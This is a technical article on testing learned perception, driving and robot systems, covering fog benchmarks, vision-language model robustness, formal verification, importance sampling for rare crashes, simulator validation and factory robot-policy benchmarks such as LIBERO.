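*FogDrive* (2026) pairs each clear scene with versions at three densities of synthetic fog, so only the fog differs. Adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every density. Training the detector on foggy data worked better than removing the fog from images before detection. Standard measures of image quality did not predict detection performance, so testers can't judge how severe a condition is by how bad the image looks.

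Extra sensors helped less in tests of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 13,000 test questions based on real camera, lidar and radar recordings from fog, rain, sleet and snow. Adding lidar and radar to the camera raised one model's average score on spatial questions from 44.4% to 48.9%, while two others gained less than 2 percentage points. The models received the lidar and radar data as top-down images, so these results do not apply to systems designed to combine raw sensor data.

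In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the expected answer 92% of the time when asked for a fallback action, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always did. When asked whether a particular path was safe, they scored 54% and 72%. A model that recommends slowing down in every situation would do well on the fallback questions without recognising any danger. Gemini's lead should be interpreted with care because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the labels and questions before people checked them.

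*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that two end-to-end driving models without a language component, UniAD and VAD, kept their path errors fairly stable under sensor corruption but did poorly on collision measures. A vehicle can stay close to the recorded path on average and still hit a parked car, so path error alone can't serve as the acceptance limit.

### Stable answers from a model that isn't using the image

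DriveBench shows that a model can appear robust in a corruption test because it ignores the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave 12 vision-language models 20,498 questions about driving scenes, with clean images and 15 types of corruption. Most models scored about as well on damaged images as on clean ones. People did noticeably worse on the damaged images, which suggests that the damage removed useful information.

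Xie and colleagues then replaced the images with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. People answered 93.3% correctly with clean images. A model could guess the likely movement from the questions, which named the camera and the object's position in the picture. In the dataset behind DriveBench, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", although Xie and colleagues rebalanced the options for their test.

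These models date from 2024 and earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. Every corruption test should still include the same control, a run with no image at all, because any score achieved without the image comes from something other than visual input.

Scoring rules can also penalise the safer output. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the type of image damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for fog and 13 for darkness. Some models' replies then stated that the question could not be answered from the image. The test counts such replies as wrong, but in a car they could trigger a fallback. Testers should therefore record "cannot tell" separately.

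### How well synthetic weather predicts real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They ran the networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on the 15 synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

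| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That is reasonable for the average and for snow. For fog, the squared correlation is 0.12, so the synthetic scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

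The poor matches have plausible causes. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, whereas night makes them darker. The fog corruption lays a cloudy pattern over the whole image, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) estimates the distance of each part of the scene before adding fog, which resembles real fog more closely. It uses the resulting images for training before moving on to real fog, which doesn't require scores on synthetic fog to match scores on real fog.

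In earlier work on photographs, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found no synthetic change for which robustness correlated highly with robustness to all the natural changes it examined. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural changes much better than others.

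Even a correlation of 0.867 doesn't measure how badly any model performs, because it only concerns which models do better. Two detectors could rank in the same order in synthetic and real snow while both missed five times as many people in the real snow. A safety case therefore needs miss rates measured on real data.

Real fog data is limited. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes the DENSE dataset, which comes from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe and also includes about 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, a hall where operators control the fog density. By the zero-failure formula, 1,500 independent samples without a miss would only support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 500. Synthetic fog is therefore most useful for finding the density at which a detector starts to fail, so that testers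 can use their limited real fog data around that density.

### What a formal proof covers

Corruption tests sample a few inputs from a range. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. The usual property says that small changes to an image x₀ leave the output of a network f unchanged:

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

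The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.01, independently of the others.

A verification tool calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can take and passes these bounds from layer to layer. For example, a tiny network might have two input pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). It reports a person if the score s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is positive.

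| Value | Bounds if ε = 0.1 | Bounds if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| s | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

For ε = 0.1, the score is always positive, which proves that the network keeps reporting a person. For ε = 0.2, the bounds include negative scores, so the proof fails. The network is still safe, because within these ranges s equals 2x₁ − 1, which never falls below 0.2. The simple bounds are too wide because they treat h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, although a higher x₂ lowers one and raises the other.

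More precise tools track such relations. If the bounds are still too wide, these tools split the problem into cases according to whether a neuron's output is zero or positive. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons could produce more than a billion.

This limits the size of network that a tool can verify. In 2017, an exact method called Reluplex verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can verify some image classifiers with millions of parameters, mainly for small ε. Alpamayo R1 is much larger, with 10 billion parameters, and takes in several camera views. Formal proof is more realistic for a small plant controller with a handful of sensor inputs, or for a simple network that checks a larger one.

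ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to state a property, define the inputs to which it applies, and choose a suitable technique. It does not prescribe a value of ε for pedestrian detection, so a supplier that cites the standard must still state the property it proved and the images it used.

A proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover fog because fog changes pixels far too much. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat, with brightness 0.1, stands 50 metres away in fog of brightness 0.8. At a visibility of about 100 metres, some 22% of the light from the coat reaches the camera, and the fog supplies the rest:

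0.22 × 0.1 + 0.78 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

The pixel has changed by 0.55, which is 55 times an ε of 0.01. Raising ε to 0.55 wouldn't help, because the permitted set would include almost uniformly grey images in which nobody could find the pedestrian. Engineers can instead ask for a proof that covers all fog densities in a formula like this one. This set of images is much narrower, but the proof depends on how well the formula describes real fog.

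Such proofs also apply one image at a time, and none of them shows that the original answer was right.

### Repeated runs on one recording

Testers replay a recording many times on the release hardware and settings to check whether the system gives the same output for the same input. They compare the road users listed, the path planned and when braking starts in each run. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) reports that vision-language models can give different answers to identical or very similar prompts about a driving scene.

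Testers can easily miss rare differences if they replay a scene only once. If a planner chooses a dangerous path in 5% of runs on one scene, testers need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, which determines a model's random choices, so that only the image damage could change the output. This was right for their purpose, but an acceptance test must vary the seed if it varies in the car.

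### Transformed inputs with a known relation

Testers often don't know the correct output for a scene, such as the exact steering angle on a bend. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing the input in a way that should affect the output predictably. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) traces its use in driving to DeepTest, which changed lighting and weather, and DeepRoad, which used a neural network to generate more realistic weather images.

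Choosing a relation that is true is difficult. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations that ChatGPT proposed for vehicle perception, including that a detector should still find partly hidden objects. This relation needs a limit on how much of the object is hidden, since nobody can expect a detector to find a pedestrian when only a shoe is visible. Mirroring an image of an empty bend should reverse the steering angle, but mirroring a junction also puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road, so the relation may not hold there.

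When a test adds fog to a driving scene, it should check that the car plans to drive no faster than in the same scene without fog, rather than require identical output. Testers also need to check that the alteration hasn't changed anything else that affects the correct output. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests of a steering network with scenes altered by an image generator. If the generator also shifts a lane marking, the steering should change, and a test that requires unchanged steering raises a false alarm.

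### Detections that flicker

A detector usually reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a cyclist scores 0.55, 0.48 and 0.54 in three successive frames, the detector misses the cyclist in the second frame. *Albireo* (2026) calls such a brief miss "detector flicker" and lists partial occlusion, changes in light and motion blur among its causes.

With labelled recordings, testers can count the gaps in detection for each road user and record the longest. During a gap of half a second, a car at 50 km/h covers almost 7 metres. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) also measures how much the box around an object jitters, since jitter can make a parked car seem to be edging out.

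Some measures need no labels. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) follows each detected object across frames and calculates how often the detector misses it. This method suits large amounts of fleet data, but it leaves out objects the detector never found, so a cyclist missed in every frame doesn't worsen the score.

Tracking software can hide flicker by keeping an object on the list for a few frames after the detector loses it. Albireo allows this for two processed frames in a row. In pilot tests, allowing five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the list. Testers should therefore check the tracker's output as well as the detector's, and count both the objects that vanish and those that stay too long.

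### Old successes that a new version loses

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted the old successes that an update loses, which they call negative flips. For N test cases, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

In one of their experiments on ImageNet photographs, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 29.34%, while the negative flip rate was 5.72%. Per 10,000 images, the result looks like this:

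| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 6,404 | 572 |
| Old version wrong | 662 | 2,362 |

The new version gets 90 more images right overall, but it gets 572 images wrong that the old version got right. If those images included most of the cyclists at one junction, the new version could put cyclists there at greater risk despite its higher overall accuracy.

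A retrained network can misclassify images that the old version got right, even when the task hasn't changed. When Yan and colleagues retrained the same type of network on the same data, accuracy stayed almost the same, but 6.44% of the images went from right to wrong. Training the new version to match the old one's outputs where the old one was right cut that rate to 2.35%, though the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.24% to 30.47%. A carmaker may have to accept a smaller average improvement from an update to get fewer of these new errors.

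Testers should compare the old and new models on degraded images as well as clean ones. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can lose robustness that the old model had. For example, a new detector might find a pedestrian in a clean image but miss her when testers add spray to it.

A release rule can limit the number of negative flips for each condition and require an engineer to examine every flip that involves a person. If the system's output varies between runs, testers should replay each case several times with both versions, or they will mistake random variation for an effect of the update. Developers will want to add the flipped cases to the training data, and testers will then need new cases of the same kind.

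## Searching for rare dangerous situations in simulation and on test tracks

Many dangerous situations come from how people around the car move, such as a driver who cuts in too closely or a child who runs out from behind a van. Adding fog to a recording can't create these situations because it changes only what the car perceives. Testers would wait far too long to encounter enough of them on public roads, so they stage them on test tracks and search for them in simulation.

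### From a description to a single run

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations a car has to handle instead of counting the miles it drives. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail:

- A **functional scenario** is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in front of the robotaxi in the rain".
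- A **logical scenario** gives each quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour.
- A **concrete scenario** gives each quantity a single value, such as a gap of 12 metres and rain of 4 millimetres an hour. A simulator can run it and repeat it exactly.

An operational design domain can lose information when it is converted from words into parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, calls the mismatch between the two versions a major source of gaps in specifications. For example, if "rain" is reduced to millimetres per hour, the tests leave out the spray behind lorries.

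*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) points out that the number of concrete scenarios depends on the number of parameters, the width of their ranges and how finely the tester divides those ranges. Eight parameters with ten values each make 100 million runs, which would take a single processor more than three years at one second per run. Doubling the number of values for every parameter multiplies the number of runs by 256.

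Testers need far fewer runs if they only want every pair of parameter values to occur together at least once. For eight parameters with ten values each, 121 well-chosen runs are enough, but they cover at most 12% of the combinations of three values. Menzel and colleagues note that combinatorial methods like this produce test cases systematically but don't provide a meaningful measure of coverage.

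Testers can also select runs by difficulty. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and described each by its gap and relative speed. They calculated how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They left out the trivial cases and those harder than any the human drivers had managed, then tested 36 cases, with more of them at the difficult end.

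### What coverage can mean

A coverage figure gives the share of a list that the tests have reached, so its value depends on the list. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) gives an extreme example with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, which almost any set of tests covers. The paper also separates coverage of the operational design domain from coverage of the available driving data. If a car is supposed to work in snow but nobody recorded any driving in snow, a scenario collection can cover all the data and still miss that condition.

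Longer lists help, but experts still have to write them. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that a method based on predefined tags cannot detect scenarios that the tags don't describe. Full coverage of such a list is therefore no evidence that there are few unknown hazardous scenarios, as ISO 21448 uses the term.

Statisticians can estimate how much a list is missing from the number of types that have turned up only once. If a sample of t encounters contains f₁ such types, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is f₁/t. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which applies the idea to failures in AI coding sessions, gives an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

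f₁/t + (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/t)

Suppose analysts sort 10,000 independent traffic encounters into types and find 30 types that occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type is then 30/10,000, or 0.3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 5.4%. Narrowing the gap between the estimate and the limit to 0.3 percentage points would take about 2.8 million encounters.

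The result also depends on how finely the analysts define a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) compares this choice to defining species in ecology. With broad types such as "a vehicle ahead brakes", every observed type will occur more than once, so the estimate falls to zero even though the traffic is the same. The estimate also does not distinguish harmless new situations from deadly ones.

### Searching for failures

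The simplest search draws scenarios at random from a model of recorded traffic. The share of runs that end in a collision then estimates the collision rate in that traffic, but a good driving system may complete thousands of runs without colliding.

Optimisation finds collisions faster. A program runs a cut-in, records how close the vehicles came, and adjusts the gap and speed to bring them closer next time. It can find a collision within a few hundred runs, but doesn't show how often such a collision would happen. It may also keep returning to the same weakness. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

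Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to cause a failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied it to the planning software of a self-driving lorry from Torc Robotics. A simulated car cut in ahead of the lorry while the program added errors to the car's perceived position. The program received a higher reward for more probable errors. If the run ended without a collision, it received a penalty that grew with the distance the lorry had kept from the car.

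Warner and colleagues compared this with ordinary random sampling and with a diffusion model, a generative network they repeatedly retrained on the error patterns that brought the vehicles closest together.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

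The 94.6% measures the success of the search, not the lorry's collision rate. The zero-failure formula, applied to the random runs, gives an upper limit of about 1 in 670 for that rate under the assumed position errors. Adaptive stress testing took little computation, but its collisions tended to follow one pattern and required less probable position errors. The diffusion model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more probable. The lorry's brakes could not have prevented four of the model's nine collisions, so only five pointed to a weakness in the planner.

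The assumed errors were random shifts in position, with a standard deviation of about 2 metres along the road for a car 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues treat this as the worst performance that a sensor specification would allow, and argue that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe. That argument doesn't cover a perception system that stops detecting the car for a second.

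### Estimating how often a failure happens

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability density of a run x in ordinary traffic and g(x) its density in the altered test. I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. After n runs, the estimated collision probability is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

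If a test makes a certain cut-in 1,000 times as frequent as it is in traffic, each collision after that cut-in counts as a thousandth of a collision.

Suppose the true probability p is one in a million per run, and testers want a relative error of 10%. With ordinary sampling, the relative standard error is

√((1 − p)/(n · p))

If one run in a million ends in a collision, estimating that probability p with a relative standard error of 0.1 takes n ≈ 100/p, or 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 collisions. If an ideal sampling scheme raises the frequency of collisions to 1 in 100, about 10,000 runs will also contain 100 collisions. Each collision is then weighted by 1/10,000 to correct for the higher frequency, so the estimate is still one in a million (100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000).

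Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, describe the theoretically optimal sampling scheme, which produces only failures, in their natural proportions. It is ideal because it makes every kind of collision more frequent by the same factor. A single run would then give the exact probability of failure. But to build this scheme, testers would already have to know that probability and every possible failure.

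*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that subset simulation needs no weights because it splits the rare event into stages. If one run in ten brings the vehicles within 20 metres, one in ten of those brings them within 10 metres, and so on through six stages to a collision, the probability of a collision is one in a million. Testers only have to estimate the probability of each stage, which is about one in ten.

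### How a badly chosen scheme misleads

Suppose 60% of the collisions in the example follow cut-ins and 40% involve pedestrians who step out from behind vans. A tester who hasn't thought of the pedestrians designs a scheme that raises cut-in collisions to 1 in 100 and leaves pedestrian collisions at their natural frequency of 4 in 10 million.

In 10,000 runs, the tester will see about 100 cut-in collisions and, with a probability of 99.6%, no pedestrian collision. The estimate will then be about 0.6 in a million, which is 40% too low. Its calculated error will be only about 10%, because the calculation uses only the collisions that occurred. In the remaining 0.4% of cases, a pedestrian collision occurs and counts in full, so the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true value. The method is still mathematically unbiased, because the average over many repetitions of the whole test is correct,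 but the tester carries out the test only once.

Beh and colleagues prove an exact condition for when such estimates become reliable. It concerns the ratio of a failure's density among natural failures to its density in the altered test. For failures as they occur in ordinary traffic, this ratio must be small compared with the number of runs. Here it is 60 for cut-in collisions and a million for pedestrian collisions, so 10,000 runs are plenty for the first and far too few for the second. An earlier rule of thumb, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over all failures, would suggest that about 2,900 runs are needed, so 10,000 would wrongly seem sufficient.

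Testers can reduce this risk by running several schemes that start from different hazards and by reporting the largest weights alongside the estimate. A failure with an unusually large weight suggests that the scheme samples some dangerous situations too rarely.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to alter the simulated traffic around the car under test. The simulated vehicles normally follow behaviour learned from recorded driving in Michigan. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as a sudden lane change.

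In a related task, the goal was to make the car crash as often as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because almost all of the training data contained no danger. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every time step at which the other vehicles' actions could hardly affect the risk of a crash. In that task, these made up 99.3% of the time steps, and the network could learn from the rest.

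On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. After weighting, both gave the same crash rate. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic, but because the weights were uneven, the reduction in tests was only about a tenth of what an ideal scheme with the same crash frequency would have achieved.

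They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks with virtual vehicles around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests in ordinary traffic. The largest claimed speed-up, a factor of about 100,000, comes from this comparison.

These factors apply to a narrow problem. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. They used simplified models of traffic on the tracks. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover perception. The crash counts must be weighted to give crash rates, and those rates are only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic.

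In one variant of Feng and colleagues' method, the network learned only from traffic that it had generated itself. This variant underestimated the crash rate because the network could not learn about a kind of crash that its traffic never produced. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made a dangerous move 1% of the time.

### Testing a whole driving system

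Members of the same group have since combined this method with a kind of driving test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues propose that an independent tester first check 14 basic skills in prepared scenarios and then let the car drive in simulated traffic with added dangerous moves. In the second paper, they applied both tests to a newer version of Autoware.

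Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills tests. It had no collisions in 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crossing, but collided in 79% of cases where someone crossed elsewhere. In about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is a research platform, so this result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In one case, when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then stopped permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

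On a real track, the group tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving using a dummy child and a dummy car on robotic platforms, and the Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. The group presents this as a demonstration of the procedure. That caution is justified, because ten independent passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in such cases.

Testing should cover routine situations as well as extreme ones. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This doesn't mean ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, since most driving takes place in them, but a test plan made up only of rare events would miss most of the crashes.

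### Replayed recordings and traffic that reacts

Replaying a recording is a good test of perception, because the new software receives the same sensor data as the old. But if the new software brakes or steers differently, the recording still shows what happened after the original decision, so replay is a poor test of driving decisions.

Some simulators move the car under test but let all other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Suppose a recorded car follows 15 metres behind at 50 km/h, and the new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the old software kept a constant speed. The recorded car will hit the car under test 2.7 seconds later, although a real driver would probably have braked. Such simulators can also miss dangers. A car that hesitates at a junction may tempt an impatient driver to overtake, but a recorded car will not react to the hesitation.

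In a closed-loop test, the other road users react to the car and the car reacts to them. The Autoware fault at the roundabout depended on this interaction. Such a test needs a believable model of human drivers, including their mistakes. Feng and colleagues had to replace the standard driver models in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, because its designers had made them unable to crash.

Testers also have to decide which collisions count against the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the scoring on a public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator included many failures that were not the car's fault and missed some kinds of accident that can happen on real roads. A developer who optimises for such a score may make the car worse.

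### Generated scenes and world models

Driving systems that turn camera images directly into a path need realistic images as well as realistic traffic. A world model can supply both. It is a network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors would receive next if the car took a given action. Liu and colleagues name NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos as tools for extending their tests in this way, but think simulation does not yet match reality, particularly for human behaviour over long periods.

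The main objection is that developers train these generators largely on uneventful driving. A model trained on millions of ordinary lane changes and a handful of crashes may generate a skidding lorry that looks convincing but moves in a physically impossible way. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists three kinds of bias in existing generated tests: in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often situations occur. Its system, CrashSim, looks up records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the generated traffic.

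*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches directly over the paths of all the vehicles for dangerous behaviour, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary behaviour. The penalty rules out absurd attacks, such as five drivers conspiring to box the car in. But it relies on a model of ordinary traffic, so it can't correct that model where data is scarce. It may even steer the search away from rare behaviour that does occur, such as driving the wrong way on a motorway.

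An imperfect generator is good enough for finding weaknesses, because engineers can check each failure it produces and discard the impossible ones. Estimating a crash rate is harder because the importance-sampling weights contain f(x), the probability of the situation in real traffic. If the generator makes a dangerous swerve ten times too rare, the estimated number of crashes from such swerves will be ten times too low, and more runs won't correct the error.

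### How a simulator earns credibility

Researchers can check simulated traffic against accident records. In the traffic that Liu and colleagues used, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data, and the mix of crash types was also similar. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically overall, though it is weaker if the developers tuned the model to the same records. It doesn't show how people would react to an automated car. The group had no real data to compare for traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

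Matched runs test the car itself. Testers stage a concrete scenario with a dummy on a track several times, measure the positions and speeds, and feed the measured values into the simulator. They then compare when the car detected the dummy, when it braked and where it stopped on the track and in simulation. Repeating the track run shows how much the real results vary, so testers don't mistake ordinary variation for simulator error.

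Comparing only where the simulated and real cars stop can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the simulated camera detects a pedestrian 3 metres too early, and the simulated brakes achieve 5 metres per second squared while the real ones achieve 6. At 50 km/h the weaker brakes add about 3 metres to the stopping distance, so the simulated car stops in the right place. At 80 km/h they add about 8 metres, which makes the simulation too pessimistic. At 30 km/h they add only about 1 metre, so the simulation is too optimistic, and the real car will stop about 2 metres closer to a pedestrian than predicted.

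Testers can check for errors in simulated sensor data separately by comparing it with real sensor data. For lidar, they can count the points that land on a dummy at 20, 40 and 60 metres in simulation and on the test track. For a camera, they can run the same detector on real and simulated images and compare its miss rates at each distance. Images that look realistic to people are not enough, since a detector may depend on details that people don't notice.

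Testers should use the comparisons to state in writing where the simulator is valid, for example on dry roads, in daylight, at 20 to 60 km/h and with adult pedestrians. Under a proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, virtual confirmatory tests should likewise stay within the scope and capability of the tools. With the written statement, an approver can reject a simulated result for wet roads if all the matched runs took place on dry ones. If the brake model or the car's camera changes, the testers have to repeat the matched runs that depend on it.

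## Testing learned robots, inspection and process control in factories

A factory has walls, fixed lighting and a production schedule, so a learned component there faces less varied conditions than one in a car. The remaining variation is easy to overlook because much of it comes at once, when the factory switches to a new product.

### What changes on a factory floor

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, groups the variation that production has to handle under people, machines, materials and methods. A new operator may load trays at a different angle, and the night shift may wear jackets of another colour. Lamps age, gripper pads and cutting tools wear down, dust settles on lenses, and a forklift may knock a camera bracket. A new supplier's castings may be darker or oilier. A planner may speed up the line.

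According to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *MHI-MS Develops World's First AI-Based Corrugated Board Warp Control System* (2026), corrugated board warps when its outer layers differ in moisture, and the machine settings that prevent this depend on the type of paper. Customers in Japan now order more varied boxes in smaller lots, so the paper changes more often. The company's learned system predicts the settings for each type of paper, and the company claims flat board from the first run of each lot. A buyer should test that claim on first runs with unfamiliar paper, because an average over all runs would mostly reflect long runs on familiar paper.

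Fixed lamps and jigs prevent some distribution shift, but they also make the training data less varied. If parts always lie in the same corner of a tray, a network can learn to reach for the corner instead of the part. This works for months, until the factory buys a different tray and every pick fails. A robotaxi drives on new streets every day, so such weaknesses are likely to emerge gradually. But factories schedule most large changes in the production plan, so engineers can test before they happen. Wear and dust build up without a schedule, so they need regular checks.

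### Repeatability and success rate

Robot data sheets usually state repeatability. To measure it under ISO 9283, testers send the arm to the same commanded position many times and check how closely the positions it reaches cluster together. A learned policy chooses that commanded position, so repeatability does not capture the policy's errors. If the policy's estimate of a part's position is off by 20 millimetres, an arm with a repeatability of 0.05 millimetres will still miss by about 20 millimetres.

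Testers measure a learned robot policy by its success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. Unlike repeatability, success rate depends on the parts, the lighting and the starting positions, so it means little when reported without those conditions.

### What the robot benchmarks changed

Many researchers test robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as placing a bottle in a basket. The policies are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in object position too small to see. A policy that has memorised its movements can therefore score above 90%.

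*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks while changing seven factors, one at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
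| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |

Some of these changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. Some tests doubled the camera's distance or moved it far around the scene, which a technician would notice. Others turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, which a knock could do without anyone noticing. The averages in the table combine the large and small changes.

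Results by severity are more useful for a factory. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 model scored 63, 46 and 29 at three increasing levels of camera shift. For camera shake, it scored 66, 64 and 31.5, so a test that stopped at the middle level would have missed the sharp drop. With extra objects, scores rose from 72 to 81.5 as the labelled severity increased, which suggests that the labels don't always match the difficulty.

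The row for added or moved objects also combines two changes with different effects. Fei and colleagues found that extra objects made little difference to several models, but moving the target object reduced success sharply. When Zhou and colleagues tested moved objects separately, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while the newer π0.5 kept working until about 0.4. Their headline drop in success from over 90% to 0% applies to moved objects and altered tasks. Changes to an object's appearance or the background reduced success less, by amounts that varied between models.

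### Policies that repeat a memorised movement

Zhou and colleagues examined how the policies failed. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the model picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where it had been. The arm moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

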